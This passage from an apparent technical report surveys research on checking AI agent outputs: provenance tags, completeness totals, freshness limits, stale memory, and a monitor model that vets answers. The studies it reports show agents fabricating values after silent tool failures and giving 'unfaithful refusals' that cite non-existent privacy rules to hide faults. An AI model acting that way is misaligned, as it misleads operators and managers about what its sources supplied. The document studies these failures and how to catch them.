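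Ghosh measured the low rate of accepted lies after changing PCM's rules to fix failures in the first run. In that run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies, and 13 of those had nothing to do with outdated evidence. In one type, a person had approved a $5 refund and the message asked for $50. The second test used a slightly larger version of the same collection, so PCM might do worse on lies that Ghosh hasn't thought of.

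Checking a message takes about a millisecond. Messages with one claim are 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, and the sender waits about a second for the next signed hash of the log. Running the signer is a greater burden, because everything depends on it and anyone who got its key could forge records.

The supplier agent couldn't use PCM as it stands because PCM recognises only four claims: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a particular host, and that it wrote a particular file. The firm would need to add a fifth claim, that the bank service returned a particular balance for a particular account, and define what proves it.

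### Right number, wrong account

Even when a number has a genuine source, the agent can attach the wrong meaning to it. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, tested this with 540 questions about American company filings. Three agents searched a fixed collection of 2,163 documents and wrote short reports with citations. A program then extracted the numbers from each report and gave three verdicts on those it could match to a source or a reference answer:

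- **Value:** do the digits and the arithmetic match the cited source?
- **Binding:** does the number refer to the entity, concept, period, unit and scope that the agent stated?
- **Support:** is the source authoritative, and does it back both the number and its meaning?

Zhu and colleagues call it a "right number, wrong account" error when a number passes on value but fails on binding. Each of these examples passed the value check:

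| What was wrong | What the agent reported | What the filing showed |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | The Point72 group held 256 shares in Take-Two Interactive | One member firm held 256; the group held 2,854,645 |
| Concept | ExxonMobil's current debt was 4,892 | That was only the long-term debt due within a year; current debt was 4,955 |
| Period | The current portion of Microsoft's long-term debt was 7,832 at the end of fiscal 2026 | That was the first-quarter figure; the year-end figure was 9,227 |
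| Unit | A deferred-pay figure at JPMorgan was $0.54 million | The figure was $542 |

Such errors made up most of what went wrong. Many occurred in questions about Form 13F, on which large investment managers list their shareholdings:

| Agent | Wrong-account errors, all scored numbers | Wrong-account errors, Form 13F | Share of all failing numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.2% | 18.2% | 82% |
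| GPT-6 Astra | 5.3% | 17.3% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 14.9% | 34.3% | 68% |

The hardest questions were about the combined holding of a manager and its affiliated firms. About 91% of the numbers in these answers passed the value check, but fewer than half passed the binding check. In 86 of the 172 wrong-account errors on these questions, the agent presented one firm's own holding as the group's total.

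The agents' limited access to the documents explains some of this. They could make at most six searches per question, each returning five passages. In a separate trial, searches within those limits using standard search terms retrieved all the necessary evidence for only 57% of questions. The wrong-account category is also broad, since it includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Without those cases, wrong-account errors fall to 54–72% of failures, depending on the agent.

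The scoring program itself had bugs, and fixing them raised Claude's pass rate on binding from 70.8% to 93.8% without any change to the answers. Based on a sample that a financial analyst later reviewed, an estimated 88.0% of all scored numbers had the right meaning, close to the program's figure of 90.6%.

Zhu and colleagues could judge binding because they had prepared reference answers. A live run has none, so the supplier contract must state the required account and currency, and the checker must compare both with the tag. Otherwise, the balance of the firm's savings account could pass as its available cash.

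### Five questions that a valid tag can seem to settle

Signed tags on every figure make an answer look proven, and a reader may rely on them for five different things: that the agent cited a source, that the source is relevant, that it supports the claim, that no other source contradicts the claim, and that the agent left nothing out.

Software can check whether each value has a citation by looking for a tag, but checking whether the citation is relevant takes more work. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a model had to find out when a motorcycle manufacturer first entered racing. It called a text-recognition tool, but its answer relied only on an image description and a web search. A plain log of tool calls would have made the text recognition look like part of the evidence. To filter irrelevant citations out of their training data, Yu and colleagues removed each cited passage and ran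 the check again. They discarded the example if the answer and its provenance stayed the same.

A genuine, relevant record may still fail to support the claim. In PCM, agents name their own calls, so an agent could name an ordinary file-reading step "refund-81-approved", get a person to approve it and cite that approval as proof that the refund was approved. Ghosh blocks this by also requiring the record of what the person was asked to approve. Ghosh also tested a receiver that checked only whether the cited records were in a trusted log. It accepted 550 of the 712 lies, many of which cited true records for false claims.

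Hu and colleagues separate the question of whether a source supports a claim from whether the receipt is intact. They wrote 16 claims that shared words with the cited source but didn't follow from it, and all 16 passed. They also compared two ways of judging support on 384 human-labelled pairs of claims and sources. A rule based on shared words accepted 32% of the unsupported claims, and a version that also checked for conflicts accepted 7%. Both rates are far higher than the share of substitutions that the joint hash failed to detect.

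A single provenance tag doesn't show whether other evidence contradicts a value, because it records only the value's source. If the firm's own ledger showed less cash than the bank service, the tag on the €412,000 balance would still be valid. Wang and colleagues propose a framework that can link a claim to evidence against it, but someone or something has to look for that evidence before a link can be recorded. None of the benchmarks in their catalogue tests the whole chain of provenance, though this finding depends on their own selection and coding of the works.

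Omissions are the hardest to detect from tags, since a tag describes only evidence that is present. Ghosh lists whether evidence was omitted among the things PCM can't establish. The sender chooses which records to attach, so every attached record can be valid even if others were left out.

### A truncated list of invoices

Suppose that on Friday the payables database returns only 100 of the 140 invoices, worth €290,000, and reports success. Nothing in its output mentions the other 40. The agent adds up what it received and subtracts the total from the bank balance:

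€412,000 − €290,000 = €122,000

This is well above the €20,000 reserve, so the agent answers "yes". The missing invoices total €115,000, so the correct answer is "no".

The agent has not lied or misread anything, and there was no second page of results for it to request. Each kind of provenance check would pass:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Citation | Passes: the agent names the payables database as the source of every invoice |
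| Exact substring | Passes: all 100 amounts appear in the tool's output |
| Basu's receipt | Passes: the signature is valid and the recorded count is 100 |
| Hu and colleagues' receipt | Passes: the answer, the source and the run belong together |
| PCM, with a suitable claim type | Passes: the database did return these 100 invoices |
| Row count | Fails: 100 invoices instead of 140 |
| Control total | Fails: €290,000 instead of €405,000 |

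The binding check in NumTrace would also reject the agent's total, but only because its designers would already have worked out the right one.

A control total is a sum obtained separately from the list it is meant to check. Here, the checker asks the database for the number and total value of unpaid supplier invoices due that day. The database computes both figures itself and returns no list, so a limit on list length doesn't affect them. Counting the rows the agent received would be useless, because that also gives 100. The count in Basu's receipt has the same weakness, since it is the number of results the tool returned, not the number it should have returned.

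The count and the control total catch different faults. If the database left out one invoice and returned another twice, the count would still be 140, but the sum would be wrong unless the two amounts were equal. Comparing invoice numbers, as clause R2 already allows, would catch the error even if they were. But that comparison requires a complete list, while the count and the control total take one short query and can run before the agent answers.

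That query must not share the fault it is meant to detect. If the agent's account can see only 100 invoices, a count made through the same account will also be 100. The checker needs its own account with access to every invoice. It should also take the list and the totals from the same moment, because an invoice entered between the two queries would cause a false alarm. Neither check would find an invoice that nobody has entered.

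The contract can now require both provenance and completeness:

| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| R2. Coverage (revised) | The total includes every unpaid supplier invoice due today, once each. Before the agent answers, the number and sum of the invoices it received match a count and control total that the checker obtains separately |
| R7. Provenance (new) | Every figure in the answer has a tag with all eight fields. The software that runs the tools fills in the source, the tool call and the times; the agent cannot edit them |

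Under the revised R2, the software would compare 100 with 140 and block Friday's "yes". If the database kept returning the shorter list, the run would end as abstained, with the incomplete invoice list as the stated reason, even though the bank balance and all 100 invoices had valid tags.

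## Freshness limits: how old the data may be

A figure can have a genuine source and a complete set of records behind it and still be out of date. Suppose the supplier agent queries the bank service at 08:55 on Friday, and the service returns a copy of the balance that it saved at 17:00 on Thursday. The copy gives €455,000. A payment of €43,000 left the account overnight, so the firm now has €412,000. At 09:00, the agent subtracts the invoices:

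€455,000 − €405,000 = €50,000

This is above the €20,000 reserve, so the agent answers "yes", although the firm is €13,000 short.

At 09:00, the balance's fetch age, the time since the agent retrieved it, is 5 minutes. Its data age, the time since it was last known to be true at its source, is 16 hours. (The last record is from 17:00, though the balance may have stayed true until late that night.) The contract's freshness limit has to apply to data age. A 15-minute limit would then reject this balance, whereas with the same limit on fetch age, the balance would pass and the manager would get the wrong "yes".

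The mistake is easy to make because the agent's software can always record when it fetched a value, while only the source can supply the data time. The provenance tag has a field for each time, but a source may omit the data time. The fetch time then shows only that the data is at least as old as the fetch, so a checker should treat the age as unknown, not zero.

Web software has handled a similar problem since the 1990s. HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, lets a server attach a lifetime to a response, such as 600 seconds. A cache, which stores copies to save time, can reuse the response for that long and should then normally check with the server again. Caches also pass on an estimate of how long ago the original server produced or confirmed the response, so a copy doesn't count as new each time another machine downloads it. But if the server built the page from an old record, the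 estimate won't include how old the record already was.

Data pipelines, which copy records from working systems into a database for analysis, have freshness checks too. The pipeline tool dbt can compare the newest timestamp in a table with the current time and raise a warning or an error if the gap is too long. The team chooses which timestamp to use, and if it picks the time when the pipeline loaded the rows, the check will pass even when a job has only reloaded Thursday's balance on Friday morning.

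### Calculating a limit

How old a value may be depends on how often it changes. If changes happen at a constant average rate λ, the probability that a value is unchanged after time t is e^(−λt). *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) uses this formula to work out how long an agent's evidence can be expected to hold.

Suppose the firm's balance changes once every two hours on average, so λ is 0.5 per hour. After 15 minutes, or 0.25 hours, the chance that it is unchanged is e^(−0.125) ≈ 0.88, which leaves a 12% chance of a change. Other ages give very different results:

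| Data age | Chance that the balance has changed |
|---|---|
| 72 seconds | 1% |
| 15 minutes | 12% |
| 1 hour | 39% |
| 3 hours | 78% |
| 16 hours | 99.97% |

Solving the formula for time gives t = −ln(p)/λ as the limit for a chosen confidence level p. For 99% confidence, the limit is 0.01005/0.5 ≈ 0.0201 hours, or about 72 seconds.

An answer that depends on several values needs a tighter freshness limit. If the values change independently, their rates of change add up. Suppose the invoice list changes every four hours on average, or 0.25 times per hour. Adding the other value's rate of 0.5 gives a combined rate of 0.75 changes per hour. The chance that at least one of the two has changed after 15 minutes then rises to 17%. To be 99% confident that neither has changed, the limit must be about 48 seconds.

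These numbers depend on the assumption that facts change at a constant rate. Merimi and colleagues acknowledge that facts often change in bursts. For example, a firm may send most of its payments in one batch at night. A bank balance read just after the batch could stay correct for hours, while one read a minute before it would soon be wrong. For scheduled changes, a rule such as "read the balance after the overnight batch" is safer than an age limit based on an average.

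The formula also gives the chance of any change, however small, and most small changes won't affect the answer. The firm is €13,000 short, so only a change of at least that much in its favour would turn the correct "no" into a "yes". A 15-minute limit is therefore more reasonable than it seems from the 12% figure. If the firm had only €200 more than it needed, one small payment could make a "yes" wrong, and the manager might want a limit closer to 72 seconds. A contract can set a stricter limit for answers that a small change could reverse.

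The balance and the invoice list also don't change independently, because paying an invoice changes both. Suppose the agent reads the balance of €412,000, the firm then pays a €30,000 invoice, and the agent reads the invoice list a few seconds later. The list now totals €375,000, which appears to leave €37,000, so the agent answers "yes". But the balance has fallen to €382,000, and the firm is still €13,000 short. Both values would pass even a one-minute limit. One way to catch the error is to read the balance again after the list and start over if the balance has changed.

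### Whether agents can judge age for themselves

The contract would not need a freshness limit if agents could tell when a value was too old to use. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether they can, using conversations in which an agent had already looked something up and the user then asked a question that relied on it. The 76 scenarios ranged from published specifications, which hardly change, to stock prices, which can change within seconds. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the final question. At least five people judged whether the agent should use a tool again or answer from what it had, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which people had a clear preference.

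They scored 18 models on how often they called a tool when people wanted them to and how often they answered directly when people preferred that. The score was the average of the two, so a model that always called a tool would get 50%. Without timestamps, the models couldn't see how much time had passed, and the best one scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often whether or not people wanted a new lookup, so the timestamps made them more cautious but not much better at recognizing when people wanted one.

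The models rarely seemed to consider the timestamps. Fewer than 4% of the reasoning traces from the Qwen3 models contained a timestamp. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little effect. Detailed instructions with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little for most other models. Further training on some of the scenarios greatly improved results on the rest, though Cheng and colleagues tried this only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

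These models are now old, and the scores measure agreement with people's preferences, not whether the answers were correct. More recent work suggests that agents do better when software compares the times for them. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) examined conversations that a user resumed after the date of a scheduled event had passed. Explicit information about the time substantially reduced errors. When software outside the model compared the dates, agents never described the past event as upcoming, but they sometimes wrote as if it had taken place as planned, which nobody had verified. Showing the age of a result may not be enough. In *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), age fields on a very old result prevented the wrong action in only four of ten trials of a file-sharing task with GPT-5.5.

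### Old and new versions in an agent's memory

An agent that keeps notes between sessions may store several versions of the same fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) studied this with 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as a cyclist's team, and reported results on 468 of them. A common search method ranks stored statements by their similarity to the question. When asked for the current value, it put an outdated version first 53% of the time, because the old and new statements name the same subject.

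Putting the newest version first did not stop two models from often answering incorrectly when they also received undated older versions. Murshed compared two memory systems that always returned the same top statement, which was current for 98.9% of questions. One system also returned the older versions, while the other had overwritten them. Without dates, Qwen2.5-14B answered 32.7% of questions correctly with the older versions and 98.3% without them. When each statement showed its year, it reached 98.3% with either system. A second model, GLM-4.6, improved from 68.4% to 95.7% with the older versions when it could see the years.

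Dates helped Murshed's models far more than they helped Cheng and colleagues' models, probably because Murshed's task was easier. Those models only had to choose the latest of two or more dated statements, whereas Cheng and colleagues' models had to judge whether a single earlier result was likely to have changed, which also requires some idea of how quickly such things change. The supplier agent faces the harder task, because it has only one balance, dated Thursday at 17:00.

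Models can also struggle to choose the later of two statements. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that a higher number meant a newer fact. With the current fact and three unrelated ones, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with an outdated version of the fact reduced accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. However, the current facts were invented, and the outdated ones often matched the real world. For example, the models had to accept that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro* after an earlier statement had correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais. So some of the errors may come from what the models learned in training rather than from difficulty with the order of events.

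A new fact can also make an old one obsolete without mentioning it. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day and, months later, that they have broken a leg. The assistant should then stop planning bicycle commutes. *STALE* tests models on 400 such scenarios, with three questions about each. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the ordinary models, answering 55.2% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5.4 answered 15.7% correctly.

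In scenarios where the user's later statement concerned the same fact, such as a move to another city, Gemini recognised that the old information was outdated in 92% of cases if asked directly. If the question assumed that the old information was still true, Gemini corrected the assumption in only 30%. A manager could easily trigger this failure by asking, "Since we have €455,000, can we pay our suppliers?"

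LightMem, a memory system that Chao and colleagues tested with GPT-4o-mini, retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the questions containing an outdated assumption, but 99% of the answers to those questions were still wrong. They also built a prototype that selects which old memories to retire when new information arrives. With the same model, it scored 68.0% overall, compared with 8.7% for the model alone. Most of its lead over Gemini came from rejecting outdated assumptions. It was worse than Gemini at applying a change to ordinary requests for advice, scoring 32% against Gemini's 71% when the change concerned the same fact and 43% against 55% when it followed indirectly from another one.

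Some of the scenarios are also debatable. In one, a user who lives in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after a period of dry heat, and the answer marked correct is that the user no longer lives there. An assistant might reasonably ask whether the user was travelling.

Marking a fact as outdated has no effect unless other software uses the mark. Murshed found that Graphiti, another memory system, usually marked replaced facts as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks. The search put a current fact first for 34.7% of 150 questions. When Murshed made it prefer facts still marked as valid, that share rose to 83.3%.

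### Refreshing data before a decision

If agents can't reliably judge how old data is, software has to keep it fresh enough. In *ChurnBench*, Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026) argue that the software should do this by matching each item's refresh rate to how often the item changes. They simulated a company's software licences, staff, prices and contracts day by day and logged every change. An agent then answered 180 questions, mostly from stored copies of the data. To separate outdated answers from ones that had never been right, they counted a wrong answer as a freshness error only if it would have been correct when the software last refreshed the relevant data.

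One version of the system refreshed its copies on a schedule, and the other made them once and never updated them. One day after the first copy, both versions produced seven freshness errors. After 28 days, they differed greatly:

| Type of data | Refresh interval | Errors with refreshing | Errors without refreshing |
|---|---|---|---|
| User status | 1 day | 0 | 15 |
| Licence assignments | 1 day | 0 | 10 |
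| Prices | 7 days | 4 | 20 |
| Contract terms | 30 days | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | 45 |

The contract terms were 29 days old in both versions but caused no errors because contracts rarely changed. Prices caused errors even when they were refreshed because they sometimes changed within the week. Singh and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on the refresh interval multiplied by the rate of change. They recommend measuring how often each type of data changes instead of guessing which types matter most.

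Under the constant-rate formula, if a balance changed every two hours on average and the supplier firm refreshed its stored copy every hour, the copy would be out of date about 21% of the time. If a supplier's address changed once a year on average and the firm refreshed its copy weekly, the copy would be out of date only about 1% of the time.

Singh and colleagues also claim that cache age, by which they mean the time since the system first built its store of copies, does not predict staleness. Cache age is different from the data age of each item. Scheduled refreshing works because it keeps data age low, so their results support setting a separate data-age limit for each type of value.

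Refreshing helps only if the source is current, as it always was in the simulation. In the supplier case, the bank service would return the same 17:00 balance however often the software queried it. Refreshing every minute would keep the fetch age below one minute while the data age kept growing.

Monitoring can also hide the problem. ChurnBench's software counted how often the agent read an item past its refresh interval. The count was zero with refreshing because nothing had expired, but it was also zero without refreshing because the software skipped the check. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend recording when each item was last refreshed.

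The experiment used one model and synthetic data, and it did not compare different refresh intervals. With refreshing on, the agent got 63 of the 180 questions wrong after 28 days, but only four of those errors came from stale data. Most of the rest came from questions for which the system had no prepared query.

### Checking again before acting

Data that is fresh when an agent decides may be stale by the time somebody acts on the decision. Merimi and colleagues give the example of an assistant that chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the electricity company announces that it will cut power to the area from 19:50. The choice was right when the assistant made it, and more research before the announcement could not have revealed the problem.

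They split the age of evidence at the time of action into two parts. The freshness gap runs from the last check of the evidence to the decision, and the execution gap runs from the decision to the action. Better data can shrink the freshness gap to zero, but the chance that the evidence still holds is still at most e^(−λt), where t is the execution gap. If the manager gets the supplier agent's answer at 09:00 but is in a meeting until noon, even a balance read live at 09:00 has only a 22% chance of being unchanged when the manager acts on it.

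Merimi and colleagues tested this with invented decisions and streams of news. In three sets of decisions, models that had perfect information at the start and received nothing afterwards were right in 36.0%, 45.5% and 50.0% of cases. A model that never revises a decision is right exactly when the decision should stand, and the researchers had either fixed or randomly drawn the number that should. The figures therefore follow from the test's design and don't show how often real decisions go out of date.

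The more useful experiment tests how to give an assistant the news that affects its decisions. When the assistant makes a decision, Merimi and colleagues' system records the evidence for it, the deadline for changing it, and a list of watch conditions, which are events that would undermine it. For the restaurant, one condition might be a fault at the substation that supplies the district. Software compares each news item with the open decisions and passes the best matches to the model, which reconsiders those decisions before their deadlines.

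In a set of 128 decisions, half of which needed to change, watch conditions delivered 92% of the decisive news. They also delivered 20 misleading items, compared with 89 when the software searched all the background information stored with each decision. With watch conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the right final choice in 91.4% of cases, compared with 64.1% for Qwen3-235B and 61.7% for Ministral 8B.

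Those two models changed their choices too readily. In 16 cases where a disruption would end before the planned activity began, both abandoned the original choice every time, even when given only news related to the decision. Claude kept the original choice every time. In another set of decisions, a simple rule that discarded news of disruptions starting after the activity raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 85.3% to 92.0%, although with 75 decisions this difference could be due to chance.

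These findings don't contradict those of Singh and colleagues, because the two groups studied different problems. ChurnBench froze the data while the agent answered, so nothing could change after a decision. Merimi and colleagues began with perfect evidence, so no decision started from stale data. Refreshing the data may be enough when an agent acts at once, but when hours pass between the decision and the action, a person or system has to revalidate the decision by checking that the reasons for it still hold.

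For the supplier answer, this takes only two lookups and a subtraction, so the agent doesn't need to watch the news. Revalidation still leaves a short gap between the last check and the action. If an agent were making payments, the payment system could close the gap by checking the balance and sending the money as a single operation. Similarly, HTTP lets a server refuse an edit to a record that has changed since the sender read it.

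The supplier contract can now limit the age of its data both when the agent answers and when the manager relies on the answer:

| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| R8. Freshness (new) | When the agent answers, the balance and the invoice list each have a data age of at most 15 minutes. A value without a data time does not pass. The agent reads the balance before and after the list, and the two readings match |
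| R9. Revalidation (new) | If either value is more than 15 minutes old when the manager wants to rely on the answer, the software first repeats the lookups and the comparison |

Software outside the agent has to apply both clauses, using its own clock and the data times the sources supply. On Friday, it would reject the €455,000 balance under R8 because the balance was 16 hours old. If the agent had instead read the live balance and correctly answered "no" at 09:00, R9 would require a new check at noon, by which time a customer's payment might have covered the missing €13,000.

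## What agents do when a required source fails

When clause R2 or R8 of the supplier contract rules out an incomplete invoice list or an old balance, the agent can either tell the manager that it has no usable balance or answer as if it had one. Which it does depends largely on how the source fails. In a signalled failure, the tool call reports an error, such as a timeout. In an unsignalled failure, the call reports success but returns no usable value, for example "[REDACTED]" in place of the balance. An agent fabricates when it states as fact a value that its sources did not supply.

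### Reported errors and false reports of success

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of failure using 1,024 questions about fictional internal systems. The questions covered eight types of failure and 16 subject areas, such as banking, stock levels and medical results. Each asked for an exact value, such as an account balance, that only a tool could supply. The software forced Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to call the tool, which returned the same unusable result however often the model retried.

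A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted the answers into four groups. If the tool reported success but gave a balance of "#Zx!!", the possible answers were:

- **Honest report:** the agent says that the service returned an unreadable value.
- **Unfaithful refusal:** the agent says that it isn't able to access balances, although the tool exists to supply them.
- **Hedged answer:** the agent passes on "#Zx!!" with a warning that it may be corrupted.
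- **Fabrication:** the agent invents a balance, or passes on "#Zx!!" as if it were one.

Sethi and colleagues count fabrications and unfaithful refusals as dishonest, regardless of why the model produced them. They exclude 336 questions about values outside the tool's stated purpose from their main analysis, because an agent that refused for that reason would be telling the truth. On the other 688 questions, 14.10% of answers were dishonest when the model was prompted to base its answer on the tool's value, and all but one of these were fabrications.

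The rate varied greatly with the type of failure:

| Failure | What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted | Success, with "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |
| Corrupted | Success, with unreadable characters | 23.3% |
| Stale | Success, with an outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Wrong structure | Success, without the field that held the value | 14.0% |
| Empty | Success, with no data | 8.1% |
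| Truncated | Success, cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Server error | An error | 0% |
| Timeout | An error | 0% |

The model never answered dishonestly when the tool reported an error. Across the six failures that the tool did not report, it answered dishonestly 18.8% of the time on average. It did so most often when something other than a value appeared where the value should have been.

The instruction to rely on the tool explains only part of this, since 10.17% of answers were still dishonest without it. Sethi and colleagues also examined the prompts supplied with nine frameworks (software kits for building agents) and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails. They tested three of these prompts, and the share of dishonest answers was 12.06% with smolagents, 13.41% with LlamaIndex and 24.67% with CrewAI. The last two figures come from a simpler test without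 a live tool loop.

Fabrication is much less common when tools work. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) asked 19 models 750 questions that required a tool, and the tool always returned a usable value. Models invented details in 0.13% to 2.42% of cases, depending on the model. They skipped the required call in 12% to 29% of cases, so a checker also needs to confirm that the call took place.

An unfaithful refusal can do a different kind of harm because it hides a system fault by citing a rule. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four older models, including GPT-4o, empty or broken results from tools that reported success. With a neutral prompt, one of 396 answers was an unfaithful refusal. When Singh added ordinary safety wording about privacy and restricted information, the number rose to 15 of 380. Nine of the 15 involved medical records. In one, the agent refused to give a patient's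 allergies, citing "privacy and security protocols" that did not exist. An operator reading this would think the system was protecting the patient and have no reason to look for a fault.

Singh also classed 56.6% of the answers under the neutral prompt as fabrications, but used a broader definition than Sethi and colleagues. Singh's definition counted replies such as "there is no profile data available" when the tool had returned an empty or null result. Some of those replies may be reasonable, because an empty list can mean that nothing matched.

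### A line that declares the failure

Sethi and colleagues then tried three changes to the prompt on the same 688 questions:

| Change to the prompt | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| None | 14.10% |
| Add an instruction to verify the tool's result | 6.54% |
| Replace the instruction to rely on the tool with one to verify its result | 4.51% |
| Add a required status line | 0.87% |

The status line comes before the answer and must read either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". The model must choose FAILED for any result it can't use, such as an error, a missing or redacted value, garbled text or wrongly structured data. Adding the line improved 92 answers and made one worse.

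Sethi and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model can do after it finds a problem. An instruction to verify directs the model to inspect the result, but the rest of the prompt still requires an answer and offers no alternative. The status line supplies one. Removing the instruction to rely on the tool was not clearly better than keeping it and adding a check, which suggests that the model's reliance on tools was not the main problem.

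This explanation is plausible, but the status instruction also lists most of the failures used in the test. The model may have done better partly because of that list, and the reported comparisons do not separate the list's effect from the status line's. A more serious gap is that every question had an unusable result, so an agent that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore does not show how often the line would make an agent reject a good balance.

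The line also had less effect in the framework prompts. It reduced the dishonest share from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents, from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex, and from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI, which was tested on half of the subject areas.

Even so, the line is useful because ordinary software can read it. Between 99.7% and 99.9% of answers marked FAILED were honest reports. When the model left the line out, 46% to 49% of its answers were fabrications, so a missing line is a good reason to block an answer. Some answers had a correct FAILED line followed by a false explanation, so the line does not guarantee that the rest of the text is accurate.

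All these rates come from simulated tools and mainly from one older, inexpensive model. Sethi and colleagues tried a few of the prompts on three other models and saw the same general pattern. The judge came from the same family as the main model and might have favoured its answers. One person checked 30 of the judge's labels and agreed with 94.4% of those on in-scope questions. This agreement is reassuring, but the sample is small.

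### When partial data look complete

In the first experiment, the truncated results stopped before the requested value, so the model could see it was missing. A fault is harder to notice when a tool returns several good rows and leaves out the rest. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, included this kind of fault in 30 tasks that used real files, databases and a local web server. Their software made a chosen tool call fail in one of nine ways. Some faults were temporary, so a retry had a 50% chance of working, while others persisted. Each task had another route to the answer.

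Four agents completed 2,100 runs with a planned fault. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the known correct one and classed it as correct, fabricated or an honest failure:

| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
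| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often. A buyer who compared only their success rates would miss this difference.

"Fabricated" is broader here and covers any wrong or unsupported value that the agent stated as fact. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent, without inventing any data, added them up and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The supplier agent made the same mistake when it added up 100 of the 140 invoices. Agents might also have made some of the errors even if no fault had occurred, so the 17.3% isn't comparable with the 14.10% in the first experiment.

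Partial data led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, the highest rate for any fault, followed by malformed output at 16.4%. When the operating system denied access to a file, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest failure and 15.3% in fabrication.

An error message makes fabrication less likely but, as that 15.3% shows, doesn't prevent it. The zeros for signalled failures in the first experiment may not apply more widely, because the agent there had only one tool and one value to find. In the tasks behind the 15.3%, it could look elsewhere for up to 20 steps, which gave it more chances to recover but also to settle on a wrong value. Roig (2025) read 900 agent runs by hand for *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* and found that agents similarly tended to replace something missing with a plausible alternative.

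### Accepting faulty data at first contact

Kaynar and colleagues argue that fabrication usually begins when an agent first sees faulty data, well before it has retried many times and is running out of steps. The agent accepts the data without question and builds its answer on them. They call this silent ingestion.

Part of their evidence is a count of how often agents retried a call that had visibly failed, in runs where the fault was persistent:

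| Retries | Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1,322 | 45.1% | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9% | 7.0% | 82.2% |

Most fabrication in the table did not follow repeated retries, but this doesn't show that retrying makes an agent more honest. A call that returns partial data never visibly fails, so repeating it doesn't count as a retry here, and the first row therefore contains most of the runs with partial data, the most misleading fault. When the tool denied access, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. Retrying couldn't fix a persistent fault, which helps explain why so few answers in the last row were correct.

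Kaynar and colleagues counted repeated calls separately for partial and malformed data. In 554 of the 609 runs with one of these faults, the agent repeated the affected call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. The agent repeated the call more than once in only 55 runs, too few to show whether doing so helped.

A better test of the cause kept the task, the tool and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned:

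| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial, misleading data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A statement that the data were unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Replacing partial data with a plain denial more than halved fabrication. It also raised the share of correct answers by 18.5 percentage points, presumably because agents looked for another route when the denial made clear that they lacked the data. DeepSeek's fabrication rate fell from 25% to zero. Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 37% to 33%, so weak agents may need more than a clear message.

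Agents can also ignore contrary evidence they already have. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. These counts are provisional because a language model did the labelling and nobody has yet measured how well it agrees with people.

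### A monitor and two cheaper remedies

Kaynar and colleagues tried to catch fabrications by having a second language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) monitor the agent's run. Once an error appears, the monitor reviews each further step and can advise the agent, for instance to stop repeating a call that cannot succeed. It also checks the final answer before accepting it.

An early version simply asked the model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones. The model was judging answers that it had no means of verifying. The final version uses code for three of its four checks:

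1. **Grounding:** code picks out the main values in the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool output.
2. **Surface:** if the answer contains no value to check, the agent has to restate its result.
3. **Recalculation:** for sums, averages and counts, code repeats the calculation on the rows that the agent retrieved. A correct total may not appear in any tool output, so this check runs before the grounding check can reject it.
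4. **Drift:** the monitoring model decides whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task.

A rejected answer goes back to the agent with advice, and the agent may revise it once. This limits the damage from a mistaken rejection.

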